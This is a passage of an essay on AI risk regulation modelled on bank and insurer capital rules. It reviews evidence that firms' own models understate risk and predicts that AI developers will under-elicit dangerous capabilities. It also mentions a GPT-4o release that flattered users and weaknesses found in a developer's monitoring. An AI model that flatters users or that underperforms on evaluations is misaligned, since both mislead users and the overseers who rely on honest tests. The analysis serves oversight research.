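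- **Effective compute-at-risk** is the computing power used in training, multiplied by a score from 0 to 1 for autonomy and another for reach (how many users and systems the AI model could affect).
- **Cumulative red-team hours** is the time experts have spent attacking the AI model, weighted by their independence and access.
- **The alignment robustness score** runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the AI model behaves safely under pressure.

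Mehta's example is an invented research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, with scores of 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10^25, below the top tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the scores are uncertain. Using the upper ends of their ranges, 0.85 and 0.25, gives 6.4 × 10^25, which puts the agent in the top tier.

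Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the agent, but after weighting only 588 count toward the minimum of 1,000. Its robustness score is 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. The developer must therefore isolate the agent from most of the network, stop it from changing software that other products use, give it no new users or tools, and arrange an independent evaluation.

The best idea here is to penalize secrecy. A developer that disclosed enough to narrow the ranges could leave the top tier without changing the agent. The weighting of hours also gives developers a sensible incentive to use independent testers. To make up the missing 412 hours, the developer would need about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, whose independence is weighted at 0.3, but only 412 from fully independent testers with full access.

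A more serious problem with the compute measure is that Mehta scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, and presents this moving scale as an advantage. If a rival built a system twice as autonomous as the current leader, the agent's upper autonomy score would fall from 0.85 to about 0.43, its compute-at-risk would fall to 3.2 × 10^25, and it would leave the top tier while being just as dangerous as before. A fixed scale, extended upward when necessary, would avoid this.

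Counting hours also has a weakness, because it measures testers' effort rather than what they find. A tester who discovers a disastrous flaw in the first hour adds only one hour to the total. Mehta acknowledges that a well-tested AI model isn't always safer, and that all the thresholds are illustrative. Mehta also raises the objection that the scheme might give false assurance by imitating bank ratios without the conditions that make them work, such as a balance sheet to audit and a central bank that can step in after a failure.

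Mehta proposes testing the measures in exercises before anyone relies on them, which seems the right order. Until then, a regulator could adopt the rule that greater uncertainty requires stronger safeguards, without adopting the three formulas. The PRA can express an add-on in pounds because the fault it corrects is also measured in pounds, but nobody knows how many hours of testing are equivalent to one restriction on network access.

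### A fallback too strict to use

The hardest objection is political. If the fallback costs a developer too much, the regulator won't apply it, and developers will know that. Refusing the insurer in the example costs it £10.5m a year. A developer with annual revenue of £10bn that lost a tenth of its revenue during a six-month review would lose £500m. The developer and its customers would complain to ministers, and rivals, perhaps in other countries, would take some of its business. An official under that pressure might well accept a doubtful evaluation.

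Anthropic's retreat from its commitment to pause gives the objection some support. A regulator that covered every developer in its market could remove their worry about losing ground to local rivals, but not their worry about losing ground to foreign ones.

Milder measures, such as OpenAI's limits on Astra and Anthropic's training delay, have fared better. A regulator should probably adopt a similar measure as its ordinary fallback, such as restricting the new AI model to approved customers while everyone else keeps using the previous one. The developer would still earn money, which would make it easier for the regulator to refuse approval.

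The regulator can't make the fallback too attractive either. If a full evaluation costs £20m and the fallback costs £5m, a developer would save £15m by accepting the fallback. That may be acceptable if the fallback is safe, just as an insurer can stay on the standard formula for ever, but not if the restrictions only partly control the danger and the regulator was relying on the evaluation to reveal the rest.

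For the worst dangers, the only safe fallback may be one that is deeply unpopular in the market. A legislature could write the fallback into law beforehand, so that the official who applies it to a popular product doesn't also have to justify having the rule. The law could also lift the restrictions on the developer in stages, the reverse of how the PRA's proportional add-on works, with each restriction ending when a specified test rules out the danger it was meant to control.

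## Whether approved models understate risk

Approval, validation and the threat of an add-on are supposed to stop a firm's own model from understating risk. The best evidence on whether they do comes from banks, because loan defaults and trading losses happen often enough for researchers to count. The evidence on insurers is harder to interpret.

### Lower requirements at insurers

Cohn reported in 2015 that insurers' capital models typically produced a lower solvency capital requirement than the standard formula. The lower requirements could mean that the models understate risk. But accurate models would show the same pattern, because insurers with less risk than the formula assumes have the most reason to apply for model approval.

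Suppose the standard formula requires 100 in capital from each of ten insurers, whose true needs are 55, 65, 75 and so on up to 145. The formula is right on average, but only the five insurers that need less than 100 gain by applying to use their own models. If those models are perfectly accurate, the five insurers' requirements will fall by 25% on average, to 75, even though no model understates risk.

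The industry would still hold too little capital. The five insurers with capital models would hold 375 and the other five would hold 500, a total of 875 against a true need of 1,000. The whole shortfall is at the insurers that stayed on the standard formula, so a supervisor who checked only the capital models would miss it.

Supervisors have found some optimistic choices in approved capital models. For example, two models in EIOPA's market risk study left out downgrades and defaults. These cases show that such faults occur, but not how common they are. An early draft of *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) cites work by Becker and Opp, who found that insurers given more discretion over their capital calculations ended up with much lower capital. Those insurers may have understated their risks or measured them more accurately, and we can't tell which without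 comparing their capital with their risks.

### German loans before and after approval

Under Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own risk models to set how much capital it held against its loans. The main input was the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower defaults within a year, and a lower PD meant less capital. Different banks should arrive at similar PDs for the same borrower, because a default on one loan normally triggers a default on the borrower's other loans.

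The fuller version of the same study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), used the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Supervisors approved risk models one portfolio at a time. So for several years, the 45 banks that had chosen to use their own models had some loans whose capital requirements depended on the banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) and others whose models were still awaiting approval. The banks reported PDs for both, so the researchers could compare two banks' PDs for the same firm when only one of them affected capital.

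Estimated probabilities of default (PDs) for the same firm in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when they were used to set the capital requirement. At the median PD of 0.38%, correcting this would raise the requirement for an unsecured loan from 5.19% of the loan to between 5.85% and 6.09%.

Behn and colleagues also compared the PDs with actual defaults. They divided the loans in approved portfolios into four equal groups:

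| Reported PD | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported PD | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, using reported PDs | Using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The understatement was worst for the borrowers that looked safest, where a small cut in the PD saves the most capital. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7bn for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more. That figure depends on defaults in five years that included a downturn, so it is less reliable than the comparison between banks. But the downturn can't fully explain the understatement, because in each of the five years PDs in approved portfolios were too low on average, while the same banks' PDs in portfolios awaiting approval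 were about right or slightly too high.

For loans made in the year after the reform, banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) understated 2010 defaults by about one percentage point more than for loans made in the year before. PDs on existing loans didn't change significantly when those loans moved to the new rules, so the banks don't seem to have simply rewritten old estimates. Cutting hundreds of old PDs at once would have attracted a supervisor's attention, but a supervisor would find it much harder to catch a loan officer who leaves out a bad impression of a new borrower's management.

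Low estimates can also arise without any bias, because the most optimistic bank may win the loan. Suppose five banks estimate a firm's probability of default, which is really 1%. Each bank is right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 0.2 percentage points. If the bank with the lowest estimate wins the loan, the winning estimate will average about 0.77%, which is 23% too low.

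Behn and colleagues couldn't rule this out. However, they found that banks charged higher interest on loans for which they reported lower PDs for capital, even when lending to the same firm, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. The use test is meant to stop insurers from using one assumption for prices and another for capital in this way. The interest rates are weaker evidence than the PDs, because the researchers had to reconstruct the rates from other records and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

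### American banks rating the same borrowers

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used confidential US data on loans shared by several banks. The data included probabilities of default (PDs) from 15 large banks for 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's PD with the median PD that banks reported for the same loan. On average, the most optimistic bank's PDs were 25% below the median, and the most cautious bank's were 69% above it.

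Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs. If a bank's Tier 1 ratio (core capital divided by risk-weighted assets) was one percentage point lower, its PDs were about 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the sample's median PD. The link was stronger for relatively large loans, riskier borrowers and private companies, about which outsiders have less information.

This comparison shows which banks were more optimistic, but not which were right. Well-capitalized banks might also be more cautious in general. Plosser and Santos therefore compared each bank with itself over time, and the link with capital remained. Even so, a low PD alone isn't evidence of shading. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, connects banks' disagreements about the same loans to their credit models and private information as well as their incentives.

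### Trading losses at banks short of capital

Researchers can check banks' risk forecasts directly against their trading losses. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) counted how often trading losses at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks exceeded the banks' reported value at risk. If a 99% forecast is accurate, losses should exceed it on 1% of trading days, or about 0.63 times in a 63-day quarter. Across 497 quarterly results from 2002 to 2013, the average was 0.54, so a supervisor who looked only at the overall average would have found nothing wrong.

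But banks averaged 0.09 breaches a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 after that. The financial crisis could have caught every bank by surprise, so Begley and colleagues controlled for conditions in each quarter and lasting differences between banks. They found that a bank that began a quarter with one standard deviation less equity had 1.17 more breaches that quarter, an increase of about twice the overall average. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

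A bank that is short of capital might also have a worse risk model. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used the boundary between the green and amber zones in the Basel rules. A bank with four breaches in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five already faces closer scrutiny and has less to lose. Banks just over the boundary had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. This supports the incentive explanation if the quality of risk models doesn't change at the boundary. But a fifth breach is some evidence of a worse risk model, so the result isn't conclusive.

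Sizova later found evidence of under-reporting in a larger data set. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova looked at how it might happen. Banks choose their simulation method, the period over which they measure losses and how much past data to use, and those with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. For example, a bank can lower its value at risk without saying anything false by leaving a turbulent year out of its data.

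### When capital is scarce and judgement is hard to check

The German, American and trading studies all found lower risk estimates at banks with less capital. The German study found no understatement in loans from banks with capital ratios above 16.7%. This pattern is hard to explain by random error, because honest mistakes should not depend on how much capital a bank has.

The evidence that shading depends on discretion is a little weaker. That claim fits the German results on new loans, the American results on private companies and the choice of trading methods. German banks that could estimate more inputs themselves also had lower capital requirements and higher losses, but this difference was often not statistically significant after Behn and colleagues controlled for the bank and the borrower.

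The loan studies also seem to disagree about which borrowers' risks banks understate most. In Germany it is the safest borrowers, and in America the riskiest. This is partly because the German comparison is proportional, while the American one is in percentage points. Cutting a PD from 0.2% to 0.1% halves it but lowers it by only 0.1 points, while cutting a PD from 5% to 4% lowers it by a full point but only by a fifth.

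Approval did not prevent the bias in Germany, although the process was demanding and was followed by annual validation. Behn and colleagues suggest this was partly because supervisors examined risk models one at a time, so they had far less data on each than the researchers had on all of them together. The supervisors also didn't see the interest rates.

None of this shows how much insurers understate their risks. EIOPA could find out more by running the American test on the results of its market risk study, to see whether the insurers with the least spare capital report the smallest losses. The study has about 20 participants, so EIOPA would probably need several years of results.

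### What supervisors have found since

The European Central Bank (2021) reviewed the risk models that the large banks it supervises were using for regulatory purposes and produced over 5,000 findings. Its corrective measures raised risk-weighted assets for the models it investigated by 12%, or about €275bn. Some of the increase may reflect a supervisor's preference for caution, but the ECB attributed it to the models having underestimated the banks' risk.

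More recent figures look better. The European Banking Authority (2026) compared the probabilities of default (PDs) that banks used to calculate capital requirements at the end of 2024 with the PDs in their accounts. At the median bank using the advanced approach, the accounting PD was 81% of the capital PD for general corporate loans and 63% for residential mortgages. Capital PDs were therefore usually higher, as they should be, because they include safety margins.

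Accounting PDs aren't a neutral benchmark, though, because a lower PD reduces the losses a bank must recognise in advance. The EBA also found that default rates on most retail lending had risen since 2022, in some cases by more than the PDs had, so the margin of caution may be shrinking.

*Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), an EBA staff paper, tested banks' estimates of default probability across the EU against defaults from 2017 to 2024. According to the consultancy Advisori's summary, *PD Model Backtesting in the Spotlight*, between 3% and 17% of lending to small and medium-sized companies looked miscalibrated, and correcting this would lower banks' Tier 1 ratios by only 0.04 to 0.10 percentage points. This result is much less alarming than the German one, perhaps because of tighter rules. But it covers only one kind of lending, in a period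 when pandemic support probably kept some companies from defaulting.

### The defence of firms' own models

Insurance Europe argues that the record of banks is a poor guide to reinsurers because banks before the 2008 crisis treated their models as tools for calculating regulatory capital, while reinsurers use theirs to run the business. This argument is only partly convincing, since German supervisors required banks to have used a risk model internally for at least three years before approval, and the approved models still understated defaults.

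A better argument is that some insurers choose to hold far more than the SCR, for instance to keep a good credit rating. Insurance Europe mentions a standard of one in 1,000 years instead of one in 200. An insurer well above its legal minimum gains little by understating it, and the German banks with the most capital didn't understate defaults. But this gives no reassurance about an insurer close to the minimum.

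Insurance Europe also points out that reinsurers have survived disasters since the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. Their survival is weak evidence about capital models, since even models of natural catastrophes date only from the 1980s.

The strongest part of the defence is that standard rules also misprice risk. Before Basel II, banks had to hold the same capital against loans of the same size to nearly all companies. Suppose two loans each require €8m of capital, and after expected losses the safer one earns €0.8m a year and the riskier one €1.2m. The bank earns 10% on its capital from the first and 15% from the second, so the rule encourages it to take the extra risk. After the reform, German banks with their own risk models increased lending most to borrowers they rated as safe, although those were also the borrowers whose estimated probabilities of default were furthest below actual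 default rates.

The approved risk models were also better than models awaiting approval at telling which borrowers would default. They ranked borrowers well but underestimated the overall level of risk. A supervisor could keep the ranking and raise the overall estimate, which would preserve much of what the defenders value.

### A prediction about AI developers

If AI developers respond to incentives as these banks did, their evaluations can be expected to make AI models look safer than thorough, disinterested tests would. The bias should be greatest when a release is commercially urgent and the method leaves the most to judgement. A developer under pressure to launch is in much the same position as a bank that is short of capital.

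Much of the judgement lies in elicitation, the work of drawing out what an AI model can do. Testers choose the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, and whether to train the AI model further on similar tasks. If they do too little, the AI model scores below its full ability, which is called under-elicitation. Suppose an AI model scores 42% on a dangerous-capability test with a threshold of 50%, and two more weeks of work on the prompts would raise the score to 55%. A developer that plans to launch on Friday can stop at 42% and report that score accurately.

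Testers may also check alarming results more carefully than reassuring ones. Even if every correction they make is right, the results as a whole could then understate risk, as could an insurer's capital model if the insurer fixed only the errors that overstate risk.

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to justify the assumption, among others, that testers have adequately elicited a model's abilities. For misuse, they think developers may be able to do this by giving testers more access than attackers would have, such as a model without safety training that testers can train further. For danger from a model acting on its own, testers would have to get close to the true limit of its ability, and in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart were unsure how anyone could show that they had done so. This suggests that urgency will distort tests of autonomous behaviour more than tests with fixed questions that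 each have one right answer.

To test this, an outside group could repeat each developer's evaluation on the same AI model and subtract the developer's score from its own. The gap should be wider for urgent releases, especially on tests that leave a lot to judgement. The group would have to define urgency in advance, for example as a release within a month of a rival's stronger AI model.

The small number of releases is a serious obstacle. Suppose urgency adds five points to the gap, and gaps vary between releases with a standard deviation of ten points. Researchers would need about 63 urgent releases and 63 others to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. Five developers that each released an AI model every 110 days would take more than seven years to produce that many. Using several tests per release would help, but by less than the number of tests suggests,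 because the same staff and deadline would affect every test of a release.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Several recent cases give mixed evidence on the prediction, and they are too few to test it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, despite uneasy comments from some expert testers, which gives the prediction some support. Like the German loan officers' impressions of new borrowers, the comments were the kind of evidence that is easiest to discount. METR's discovery of weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring is less relevant, because new reviewers often find faults even when the first reviewers were unbiased.

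OpenAI's treatment of Astra counts against the prediction, because the company chose the cautious way to count refusals when a release was approaching. The UK AI Security Institute's later tests also supported the Critical rating for cybersecurity, but this is weaker evidence against the prediction. Astra's successful attacks had left little room for judgement about that rating, and the prediction implies little bias in such cases.

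Hsu and Arnesen compared OpenAI evaluations with real use and found that the evaluations made AI models look worse than they were. This is a further reason for caution, but it doesn't rule out bias in dangerous-capability tests, which measure what an AI model can do rather than how it behaves.

None of these cases includes a measure of how urgent the release was. They are also not a random sample, since most became public because the developer disclosed them or something went wrong. Behn and colleagues could detect shading because they had records of more than 200,000 loans. A regulator looking for shading in AI evaluations would need every configuration the developer tried, the scores it left out of the system card, and the release date it was planning for when testing began. The EU's AI Office could probably already request these records under Article 91.
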